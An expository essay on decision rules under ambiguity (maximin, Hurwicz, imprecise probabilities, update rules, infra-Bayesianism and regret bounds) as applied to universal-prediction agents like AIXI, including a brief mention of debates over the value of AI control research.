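People's choices in the urn problem show some aversion to unknown probabilities, but they don't show that people follow maximin and assume the worst, because a Hurwicz agent with any α below 1/2 makes the same choices. They also don't show that the aversion is rational. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that someone who may bet on either black or yellow can toss a fair coin to decide which. The probability of winning is then half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow, so betting this way is as good as betting on red.

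### The axioms behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maximin a foundation in their 1989 paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* by finding axioms for an agent's preferences that make it behave as if it were maximising a lowest expected utility. Several of these axioms also apply to ordinary expected utility. For example, the agent must rank all its options consistently and must not prefer an option that does worse in every state of the world.

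Two axioms distinguish Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory from ordinary expected utility. Ordinary expected utility requires independence, which means that an agent who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. A maximin agent can violate the full requirement. Suppose it prefers a sure 5.5 to a ticket that pays 10 on red, because the ticket has a lower expectation of 5. If we add a ticket that pays 10 on blue to both options, the preference reverses, because the blue ticket hedges the red one but adds risk to the sure payment. The two tickets together pay a certain 10, while 5.5 and a blue ticket have a lower expectation of 8.5.

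The other axiom is uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The lower probability of winning is 0 for a bet on black and 0 for a bet on yellow, but Raiffa's coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent meets all the axioms if and only if it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

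The theorem gives no reason for caution to someone who doubts that ignorance calls for it, because caution is already built into one of the axioms, uncertainty aversion. If we reverse that axiom, we get an agent that maximises its highest expected utility instead.

The set in the theorem also comes from the agent's choices and may differ from the set its evidence supports. Suppose red's probability could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. A Hurwicz agent with an α of 1/4 values a ticket that pays 10 on red at 5.5 and one that pays 10 on blue at 3.5. A maximin agent with a narrower range, from 0.55 to 0.65, assigns the same values and makes the same choices between bets on the two colours. So we can't tell from these choices whether an agent is mildly pessimistic about a wide range or fully pessimistic about a narrow one. With a semimeasure, the core fixes the range in advance, but the axioms don't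 determine how pessimistic the agent should be about it.

### Kosoy's argument from guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy defends maximin by pointing to what it can guarantee. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alex Appel for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis in this theory is a convex set of distributions, which can describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that every second bit of a sequence is zero, with no restriction on the other bits.

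A Bayesian could average over all the distributions in this set, but the average would make definite predictions about the unrestricted bits. Kosoy objects that an agent can only work with distributions that are simple enough for it to compute. An agent that relied on one of them would in effect become certain that the whole world is that simple.

Suppose instead that the agent calculates each policy's lowest expected utility over the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the policy will do at least that well on average, and maximin chooses the policy with the highest such guarantee. The upper expectation gives no such guarantee, so an agent that turns down a sure 6 because the coloured light might be worth 7 could get an average of only 5.

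This argument doesn't apply directly to the core of a mixture, because the true distribution may lie outside the core. Every computable measure lies outside the core of the universal mixture. For example, waiting for the light has a lower expectation of 5, but it is worth 0 if the program that always prints blue is correct.

In Kosoy's theory, each hypothesis in the mixture is itself a set of probability distributions. The agent finds the lowest expected utility within each hypothesis, then averages the results using its prior. Any guarantee then depends on one of the hypotheses being true and on the agent learning to rely on it, so the theory needs regret bounds, which limit how much the agent can lose while it learns.

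One critic objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke within the next few seconds, but he doesn't plan on that basis. Kosoy answers that the prior contains hypotheses that put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn one of these. The agent assumes the worst only about whatever its hypotheses leave open. The agent waiting for its light is likewise pessimistic about the missing 0.2 but not about the other 0.8.

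### Is the missing mass likely to go badly?

Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic about uncertainty, even when no probabilities can describe it, but he suggests a technical one involving the universal mixture. Suppose a short program prints the history x and then stops. A slightly longer program prints x and then always prints whichever percept leads towards the lowest possible utility. This works if a program can compute how low utility can go after each history and if the agent's actions don't affect that limit.

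The extra instructions have a fixed length, however long x is. Since each extra bit halves a program's weight, the program that prints the worst continuation has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of the program that stops. So if the mixture loses a lot of mass after a simple history, it also assigns a substantial probability to disaster.

But another short program prints the best continuation, if a program can compute how high utility can go. Wyeth therefore suggests that the universal mixture may behave more like a Hurwicz agent than a maximin one. The balance would depend on which program is shorter, and so on the choice of universal computer. These programs also affect only the probability the mixture has assigned, so an agent that gives them weight and then assumes the worst about the missing mass is being cautious twice.

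One reply to Wyeth is that an agent can't control what it can't predict. AIXI tries to bring about outcomes it values highly. Where its predictions fail, it should expect only about average results, which will usually be worse than those it could have brought about.

This is a reason to expect less, but not to expect the worst. In the perilous environment, action 2 is worth 2/3 × (1 + r), where r is the average reward after the agent's probabilities run out. If rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, r is 1 and the action is worth 4/3, so the agent should take it. It should refuse only if r is below 1/2. r could be that low if almost everything the agent fails to control goes badly, but the argument would need evidence that this is true of the particular environment.

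*Knightian uncertainty* also argues against maximin, comparing it to an imaginary Bayesian called Paranoid Perry, who seems irrational for assuming that an adversary settles everything ambiguous. With the coloured light, the worst completion gives the missing 0.2 to blue if the agent holds a red ticket, and to red if the agent swaps it for a blue one, even though the light cannot react to the ticket. Maximin makes more sense against a real opponent, and Kosoy notes in her AXRP interview that it performs optimally in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

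### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) objects to credal sets themselves. He argues that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities, because imprecise ones can allow an agent to turn down a guaranteed profit.

Suppose red and blue each have an assigned probability of 0.3, with 0.4 missing. Someone offers the agent two bets, one immediately after the other:

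- Bet A loses 10 if the light is red and wins 15 if it is blue.
- Bet B wins 15 if the light is red and loses 10 if it is blue.

An agent that accepts both bets gains 5 whichever colour appears. But each bet alone has an expected value between −2.5 and 7.5, so an agent that considers them separately may refuse both. An agent with a precise probability for red always accepts at least one, because A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and B is favourable if it is above 0.4.

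With the right prices, any gap can create this problem. In the original example, where only 0.2 is missing, a maximin agent will pay at most 5 for the red ticket and 3 for the blue one. If someone offers the tickets separately for 5.5 and 4, it refuses both, although together they cost 9.5 and always pay 10. On the termination reading, this profit isn't certain, because the light may go out.

Elga assumes that the agent knows in advance that both bets are coming, which lets a maximin agent compare whole plans. Accepting both bets is worth 5 for certain, refusing both is worth 0, and accepting only one has a lower expectation of −2.5. The agent will accept A and still want B afterwards, because B raises its lower expectation from −2.5 to 5. Wyeth and Hutter build this foresight into their agent, which evaluates policies by the utility of entire histories.

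Foresight helps less under maximality or E-admissibility. Both rules permit the agent to refuse A while planning to accept B, since B alone has an expected value above 5 if the probability of red is above 0.6. After the agent refuses A, both rules also permit it to refuse B, since B has a negative expected value if the probability of red is below 0.4. The agent can therefore end up with 0 instead of 5 without violating either rule at any step.

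One could require an agent that has refused A to accept B. Elga objects that this agent now faces the same prospects as someone who was never offered A. If that person may refuse B, it is hard to see why an earlier refusal that affects nothing the agent cares about should make a difference.

Philosophers have defended credal sets against this argument in several ways. Susanna Rinard proposed in 2015 that when the distributions in the set disagree about an option, it is indeterminate whether the option is permissible. Every distribution makes at least one of Elga's bets favourable, so her view correctly implies that refusing both is definitely wrong, even though neither refusal is definitely wrong on its own. But it doesn't determine which bet the agent should take.

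Jake Chandler argued in 2014 that at least one imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga had given no good reason to insist on the stronger version. In the same year, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

Sarah Moss compares the agent to someone who changes their mind. A person who refuses A based on one reasonable opinion and B based on another may miss a guaranteed profit without being irrational either time. The comparison is more convincing for a person who reconsiders between the bets than for an idealised agent, which would have to change its mind without new evidence.

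Maximin has a different problem with sequences, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP interview. An agent may choose a plan that balances good and bad outcomes across several possible observations. Once it makes one of those observations and updates every distribution in its set, it no longer considers the other observations and may abandon the plan.

Ellsberg's urn gives an example. Suppose the agent wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins only if it chooses correctly between red and black. Planning to choose black amounts to taking bet IV, whose lower probability of winning is 2/3. Planning to choose red amounts to taking bet III, whose lower probability is 1/3, so the agent plans to choose black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Red now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3, so maximin favours red. Wyeth and Hutter avoid such reversals by not updating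 the distributions one at a time, and the policy that is best at the start remains best later.

### Agents unaware of many possibilities

Anthony DiGiovanni applied maximality to much larger decisions in a 2025 series of essays about altruists who want to do as much good as possible for everyone their actions affect. These altruists haven't thought of many possible consequences, so he represents their beliefs by a wide set of distributions. He argues that they have no impartial reason to prefer one strategy to another unless the first is better under every distribution in the set.

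One of his examples is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they have harmful goals. In his rough model, the estimated net effect of this work is +0.0058 under one set of assumptions. Lowering only the value of a future controlled by benevolent humans, from 2 to 0.2 on his scale, changes the estimate to −0.0122. He sees no principled way to weight the two figures and thinks averaging them would bring back the arbitrary precision he was trying to avoid. He concludes that such altruists should suspend judgement about which strategies are better.

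*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* includes the objections that maximality permits almost everything once the set of probabilities is wide enough to make a difference, and that maximin does little better, because every option then looks catastrophic and the agent must pick the least terrible. A reader of *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's summary of his argument, rejected using sets altogether and cited Elga.

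An essay competition in August 2026 took DiGiovanni's summary as its target and drew 76 entries. Elliott Thornley won first place (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Thornley imagines someone who knows almost nothing about whether a claim is true and assigns it a range of probabilities from below 0.01 to above 0.99. This person has three options. The first saves 100 people if the claim is true, the second saves 100 if it is false, and the third saves one person for certain. Maximality permits the third option, since each of the others does worse under some probability in that range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two saves 50 people on average, whatever the probability.

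Even by DiGiovanni's standard, then, the coin toss is better than saving one person for certain. Thornley uses a theorem that, under standard assumptions, if an option is not best under any distribution, some lottery beats it. He recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under some distribution, a rule similar to E-admissibility but stricter.

The judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. One objected in *Results* that being best under a single distribution is very weak support, since the same option may be terrible under another. The same judge doubted that an agent must prefer to randomise. In the earlier ticket example, a lottery worth 6 beat a sure 5.5. But once the lottery has selected the red ticket, worth between 5 and 7, maximality permits the agent to take the 5.5 instead. The agent therefore needs some way to commit to the lottery's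 result, even though it will have no reason to prefer that result to the 5.5.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, argues that maximality gives too much power to outliers. If an action's expected value ranges from just below zero to 1,000,000, maximality doesn't prefer it to doing nothing worth zero. A tiny piece of evidence that moves the lower limit just above zero then produces a definite preference. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. For an action whose range includes zero, his simplest measure of how far it is better than doing nothing is

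D = (upper + lower) / (upper − lower).

Vinding's measure, D, runs from −1 to 1. In the perilous environment, subtracting action 1's certain value of 1 from action 2's range leaves a range of −1/3 to 1, so D is 1/2, a moderate preference for action 2. D equals 1 − 2α, where α is the weight at which an agent using Hurwicz's rule would be indifferent between the two actions. Here α is 1/4.

To compare two uncertain actions when neither is better under every distribution, Vinding suggests looking at the midpoints of their ranges. This gives the same ranking as Hurwicz's rule with α = 1/2. One judge objected that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example with four distributions:

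| | Expected values | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four distributions. It doesn't change the difference between A and B, but it reverses their ranking. Vinding replies that this may be reasonable if the agent is comparing ranges of total value, and that maximality's implications are worse.

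A commenter defended maximality by arguing that each distribution is only one acceptable way to complete the agent's limited information. On this view, only unanimous agreement can justify a preference, because no distribution is an outlier and a majority of them has no extra authority. Vinding doubts that there is a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable distributions. If the boundary is vague, small and arbitrary changes to it can create or remove unanimity.

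DiGiovanni's main worry about the graded approach is that the limits of the range may be too vague for anyone to say where the midpoint lies, or even whether it is above zero. This is a serious problem for altruists who have to guess those limits. It is less serious for an agent with a semimeasure, because the missing mass and the list of possible outcomes determine the lower and upper expectations exactly, even if the agent can only approximate them.

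## Learning when the gap is ignorance

An agent that treats its missing mass as ignorance has to decide after each observation how much of that mass remains. Suppose again that the agent gives weight 0.5 to a program that always prints red, 0.3 to one that always prints blue and 0.2 to one that prints nothing. The light then turns red. This refutes the blue program but not the silent one, because on the ignorance reading the silent program made no prediction.

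If the agent drops the silent program anyway, it becomes certain that the next light will be red. If it keeps the program, the 0.2 might belong to a missing forecast of red followed by anything. Red then has a probability of at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. This lower limit never rises, because even after a thousand reds, the missing forecast might have been a thousand reds followed by a blue.

### Two ways to update

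An agent that drops the silent program uses the ratio rule, which assigns probability ν(xa)/ν(x) to the symbol a after a history x. Universal prediction normally uses this rule. It is easy to defend on the termination reading, because any further observation refutes a program that had stopped.

An agent that keeps the silent program is using generalised Bayesian conditioning. It applies Bayes' rule to each distribution p in its credal set, computing the probability of a given x as p(xa)/p(x), and then takes the range of these probabilities.

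The two rules disagree almost completely about Example 8 in Wyeth and Hutter's paper, a semimeasure that loses half its mass before the first bit and then behaves like a fair coin. It gives every string of n ≥ 1 bits the probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. After any ten bits, the ratio rule gives a probability of 2⁻¹²/2⁻¹¹ = 1/2 that the next bit is a 1.

To condition the whole core, we can write each of its members as

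p = ½λ + ½q,

where λ is the fair-coin measure and q is any probability measure on infinite sequences. The measure q describes where a completion sends the lost half. Let x be the ten bits the agent has seen. The fair coin gives them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so p(x) = 2⁻¹¹ + ½q(x). The next bit is most likely to be a 1 if q puts all its mass on sequences that begin with x and then a 1. In that case, the probability of a 1 is

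(2⁻¹² + ½) / (2⁻¹¹ + ½) = 2049/2050 ≈ 0.9995.

If q instead puts all its mass on x followed by a 0, the probability of a 1 is 1/2050, or about 0.0005. The probability that the next bit is a 1 can therefore range from about 0.0005 to 0.9995.

Before the agent sees any bits, its probability for the eleventh ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. After it sees one bit, the range widens to between 1/6 and 5/6, and after two, to between 1/10 and 9/10. Statisticians call this widening dilation. It is the same whatever the bits' values are, so the agent knows in advance that looking at them will leave it less sure about the eleventh.

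Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia. Its purest form occurs when an agent starts with the set of all distributions, called a vacuous state of belief. However many reds this agent sees, its set still contains a distribution that predicted exactly those reds and then a blue, and another that predicted one more red. The agent in Example 8 starts with much more knowledge, since half its belief is a precise forecast. But the fair coin gives any particular ten bits a probability of only 1/1024, whereas a completion can put the whole lost half on those ten bits. Conditioning on those bits therefore makes the agent's beliefs almost vacuous.

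The same thing happens with other semimeasures. Under generalised conditioning, the lower probability of a after the history x is

ν(xa) / (ν(x) + Σ L(y)),

where the sum runs over all histories y that come before x on the same path. To get this minimum, a completion sends all the mass lost along the way to x followed by some other symbol. The accumulated loss can only grow, while ν(x) can only shrink.

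For the universal mixture, the result depends on the source. If a fair coin produces the observations, ν(x) tends to zero and the range for the next bit approaches the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the source prints red forever, ν(x) approaches a positive limit, because the mixture contains a program that does the same and that program keeps its weight. The agent does better in this case, but its lower probability for red never approaches 1. The ratio rule converges to the right prediction in both cases, by Solomonoff's theorem. Generalised conditioning therefore loses this convergence, which is the main achievement of universal prediction, and an agent that adopts the ignorance reading needs either a different rule or a different set.

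### Keeping only some of the completions

The ratio rule gives the same result as applying Bayes' rule only to the completions that gave x the lowest possible probability. In Example 8, these are the ones in which q gives no mass to x. Keeping the completions that predicted the data worst seems odd. The best defence is that a program that stopped producing output before x made no forecast of x, so it should get no credit for one it might have made.

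Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, does the opposite. When the agent learns that the outcome lies in a set E, the rule moves the mass on each set of outcomes to the part of that set inside E. It discards the mass on sets that don't overlap E and rescales the rest. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains that this amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave E the highest probability and applying Bayes' rule to them. Statisticians use the same idea when they choose the parameters that make their data most likely.

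In Example 8, Dempster's rule moves the lost half from "all sequences" to "all sequences that begin with x". Only 1/1024 of the mass on the fair coin remains, which is 1/2048 of the agent's total belief. After rescaling, 1024/1025 of the agent's belief is unallocated, and the range for the next bit is again 1/2050 to 2049/2050.

For any semimeasure and any observed history, this rule and generalised conditioning leave exactly the same credal set. A completion can assign the mass lost before x to any continuation of x. If one completion sends only part of that mass to x, another can send all of it there and divide it among the continuations so that the probabilities after x are the same. Discarding the completions that fitted the data badly therefore does not remove inertia, because the completions that cause it are the ones that fitted best.

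The rules give different answers when the observation is not simply the start of a sequence. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. Generalised conditioning gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1. Dempster's rule moves the whole 2/3 from "black or yellow" to black, so red has a probability of exactly 1/3. The ratio rule divides the lower probability of red by the lower probability of "red or black". Both are 1/3, since all 60 other balls might be yellow, so red gets a probability of 1.

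### What would have happened otherwise

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler explained why there are so many rules. In ordinary expected utility theory, what an agent should prefer after learning E follows from what it preferred before. We take two bets and give them the same payoff h in every case where E is false. After learning E, the agent should prefer whichever of these bets it preferred at the start. The choice of h doesn't matter because Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle requires an agent comparing two options to ignore the cases in which they have the same result.

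A maximin agent violates this principle because the payoff outside E affects which distribution is worst, so each choice of h gives a different update rule. Pires reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that, for preferences that both a belief function and a set of distributions can represent, the result is Dempster's rule if h is the best possible prize. They considered this rule suitably pessimistic because the agent acts as if disappointed to learn E. If h is the worst possible prize, the result is the ratio rule.

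Pires gives a similar foundation for generalised conditioning. Suppose that after learning E, the agent would be indifferent between a bet and a sure payment y, so that y is the bet's value given E. Her axiom requires that before learning anything, the agent is also indifferent between a sure y and a plan that gives it the bet if E is true and pays y if E is false. If every distribution in the set gives E positive probability, a maximin agent satisfies this axiom exactly when it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule.

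| Rule | Assumed payoff if the ball is yellow | Probability of red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | the worst prize | 1 |
| Dempster's rule | the best prize | 1/3 |
| Generalised conditioning | the value of the bet | 1/3 to 1 |

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan that was best before an observation is still best afterwards. Each rule in the table can make an agent inconsistent when the real payoff differs from the one the rule assumes. In the earlier bet on the urn, where the agent chooses between red and black but wins anyway if the ball is yellow, generalised conditioning makes the agent abandon its plan to choose black. Dempster's rule gives black a probability of 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the agent instead loses when the ball is yellow, the best plan is red, which wins with probability 1/3, while black might never win. Dempster's rule then makes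 the agent abandon its plan, but the other two rules don't.

Pires concedes that her rule is extreme, because the agent keeps using distributions that gave very little probability to what happened. She defends it by arguing that a cautious agent would reject a distribution only if it was sure the distribution was wrong. In Example 8, however, the agent also keeps completions that predicted exactly the ten bits that appeared, and such completions exist for every possible sequence of ten bits.

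Other economists have looked for compromises. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes a family of rules that includes generalised conditioning and the maximum-likelihood rule as special cases. The agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* starts from a benchmark distribution and a surrounding set of plausible ones. After an observation, the agent uses maximum likelihood to revise the benchmark within that set, keeping its behaviour as dynamically consistent as possible. Both proposals need more than a semimeasure provides, because a semimeasure includes neither a confidence ranking of its completions nor a benchmark among them.

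### Why Wyeth and Hutter's agent keeps to its plan

Wyeth and Hutter's agent doesn't need any of these rules, because it evaluates whole policies and the best policy at the start remains best later. We can see why by splitting the Choquet integral at a history x that the agent has just observed. The lower expectation of a policy is the sum of three parts:

- the mass lost at each earlier history y on the way to x, multiplied by the utility of the worst continuation of y
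- the contribution of all histories that begin with x
- the contribution of histories that left this path at some earlier point.

The agent's remaining choices affect only the second part. The losses in the first part have already occurred, and the worst continuation of y has the same utility whatever the agent does next. The third part depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. The agent can therefore ignore the first and third parts and maximise the integral over histories that begin with x. It then makes the same choices as under the ratio rule, so it also escapes inertia.

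It escapes because of an assumption about which histories the lost mass can go to. Suppose a fair coin with a lost half, as in Example 8, produces ten zeros. Someone offers the agent a ticket only after this history. The ticket costs 4 and pays 10 if the next bit is a 1. Under the ratio rule, the ticket is worth 5, so the agent should buy it. Under generalised conditioning, it might be worth only 10/2050, or about 0.005, so the agent should refuse.

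Suppose the agent chooses a plan before any bits appear. If it plans to buy the ticket, one completion puts the whole lost half on eleven zeros, so the plan has a lower expectation of about −2. A plan to refuse is worth exactly 0 if refusing guarantees that the agent neither gains nor loses. Refusing is then the better plan, and a perfectly dynamically consistent agent will still refuse after ten zeros. A better update rule can't help here, because the original plan already reflects the agent's inertia.

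Wyeth and Hutter's agent would buy the ticket. A history in their framework includes the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the core allows the lost mass to go to any history, including one in which the agent buys the ticket and loses 4 even if its policy is to refuse. The lost half therefore contributes −2 to both plans, and the comparison depends only on the other half. Buying gains 6 with probability 1/4096 and loses 4 with the same probability, so it is better by 2/4096.

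It is strange for an agent to worry that it might buy a ticket it has decided to refuse. This worry is more natural if utility is a sum of rewards that arrive as percepts, as in AIXI. An agent that is totally ignorant of its future percepts is also ignorant of its future rewards, whether it buys the ticket or not. The worst case is then equally bad for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers. Ignorance only prevents the agent from acting on what it has learned when some action would protect it from the worst case.

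### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. Its update rule works for any payoff on the branches that did not occur. They motivate it with two environments in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted in 2020 under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails".

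In the first environment, COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in.

When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent plans to say "heads" when the coin lands heads, it gets 1 in COPY but only 0.25 on average in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "tails" instead, it averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The best plan is therefore to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5.

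Then the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so ordinary conditioning leaves the agent completely uncertain between them. Saying "heads" now gives 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each option has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update fixes this by storing the value of the branch that didn't occur. Each member of the set is a pair (m, b), where m is a distribution that need not sum to one and b is a constant. The pair values a plan by taking its expected utility under m and adding b. When the agent observes an event E, it changes every pair as follows:

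(m, b) → (m restricted to E, b + the expected utility under m outside E).

For the coin, the tails branch was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch keeps its weight of 1/2.

| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. It can then rescale the values so that a utility of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere is worth 1. This doesn't affect its choice, because rescaling applies the same shift and the same factor to every plan's value.

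The stored value depends on the agent's own policy. If its policy had been to say "heads" when the coin landed tails, that branch would have been worth 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". The agent's best choice therefore depends on what it would have done on a branch that it knows didn't occur.

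One could object that the agent has no reason to care about that branch after seeing heads. It may now be indifferent, and its earlier preference may just be out of date. A similar question arises for Bayes' rule, since nothing forces a person's present beliefs to follow from their earlier ones. Dynamic consistency matters most to a designer, or to an earlier version of the agent, who wants later decisions to carry out the best plan made in advance. For a single distribution, the stored constant is the same for every option, so the infra-Bayesian rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

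The new rule does not remove inertia either. In the ticket example, if refusing guarantees 0, the infra-Bayesian agent refuses after ten zeros because that was its plan. Kosoy and Appel instead rely on a prior over many hypotheses, each a set that rules something out. If every option has the same worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to each option's value, so it doesn't affect the choice. The lost half doesn't affect the choices of Wyeth and Hutter's agent for the same reason.

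### Learning a guarantee

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) works out how quickly an agent can learn when its hypotheses are sets of distributions. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that it can calculate from the action and observation. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. If the hypothesis is true, the observation in each round comes from some distribution in the chosen action's set, but that distribution can change between rounds and depend on the whole history.

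For example, a robot that cleans a house might use ordinary probabilities to predict how the furniture will move, but have only a set of distributions for what the people will do. Their behaviour might even depend on how the robot has treated them before. The model can be true without describing the people exactly.

Under each model, the right action guarantees some average reward. The agent's regret is T times this guarantee, minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that fits the model. If some action has an average reward of at least 0.7 under a model, low regret means the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds 0.7. More than one model can be true, and an agent with low regret for every model will do about as well as the highest guarantee among the true models.

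The algorithm forecasts observations with a kind of prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who starts with a share of the total wealth and profits when the market's forecast lies far outside the set the model allows. The market's odds are set so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose model is true can't keep profiting forever, because it would eventually hold more than the total wealth. The forecasts must therefore come close to the true model's set. For N models, the total squared error over all rounds is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ. This bound is about 12 for 1,000 models and a δ of 0.01.

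A forecast can fit the true model and still be too optimistic. Suppose the model's only constraint is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor makes no profit. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

They apply the theory to two known problems. In robust linear bandits, a list of Z numbers describes each model, and the sets of distributions satisfy linear equations. Regret grows in proportion to √T, as in earlier work, but the dependence on Z improves from Z² to Z. In the second problem, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions where nature chooses each transition from a set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new regret bound is H√(S³AT), compared with an earlier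 bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3). A stronger assumption about the size of the rewards accounts for one factor of H in the difference. The dependence on T matters more in the long run, since with a million times as many episodes, the new bound grows by a factor of 1,000 and the old one by a factor of 10,000.

The algorithm for the second problem isn't computationally efficient, and it's an open question whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T. The bounds also require at least one model to be true. This is a weaker condition than ordinary realizability, since a model can be true while specifying very little, but the resulting guarantee may then be weak.

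These bounds don't carry over directly to an agent like AIXI. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, a true model offers the same guarantee in every round, whatever happened before, so an agent can try a bad action and recover from it. A semimeasure can lose its mass permanently after one wrong action, which leaves the agent no further rounds in which to use what it has learned.

### Predicting a set of outcomes

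*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learning without any probabilities. A hypothesis specifies only which outcomes are possible in each situation, and the learner predicts a set of outcomes. The prediction is wrong if it leaves out the actual outcome (overconfidence) or includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out (underconfidence).

One of her examples is compressing a computer file in an unknown programming language. In Python, if a file starts with "2=", the next symbol must be another "=". Many symbols could follow "2==", and the rules of the language don't determine how likely each one is.

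In the classical theory, where each situation has one right answer, the best learner's number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning has a third possibility, in which the number of mistakes grows roughly as √N.

Another of her examples, translated into coloured lights, shows where √N comes from. There are many lights, and in each round the learner has to predict the colour of one of them. One light can only be red, while the others can be red or blue in any order. Suppose a light has been red every time so far. If the learner predicts "red or blue" and this is the red-only light, it makes an underconfidence mistake every time the light comes up. If it predicts "red" and the light turns blue, it makes an overconfidence mistake, but it then knows that this isn't the red-only light.

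Suppose the learner switches to "red" after a light has been red m times in a row from the start. It makes at most m mistakes on the special light. Each mistake on another light takes more than m rounds, so in N rounds it makes fewer than N/m of those. The limit on total mistakes, m + N/m, is smallest when m is about √N. In 10,000 rounds, the learner should wait for about 100 reds and will make at most about 200 mistakes.

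Ambiguity makes learning slower even with a finite number of hypotheses. In the classical theory, a learner with 1,024 hypotheses never needs to make more than 10 mistakes, because it can rule out at least half of the remaining hypotheses with each mistake. With 1,024 lights in the example above, an adversary can force 1,023 mistakes over about a million rounds, because when the learner is overconfident about one light, it rules out only the hypothesis that this light is the special one.

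All these results assume that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. Kosoy reports that early attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods don't apply.

### Experiments with bandits

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems. They tested it on two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of two arms and each arm gives a reward with some probability. When they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

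In one experiment, the agent is right to learn nothing. Arm 1 pays a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, which might be working against the agent, chooses new probabilities at every step. In terms of missing mass, each arm has a gap of 0.4, which is just as large after every pull. The agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

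The agent would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 had produced rewards more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent chose it. The agent loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, which happens when the reward probability is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always chose arm 1 could lose 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2.

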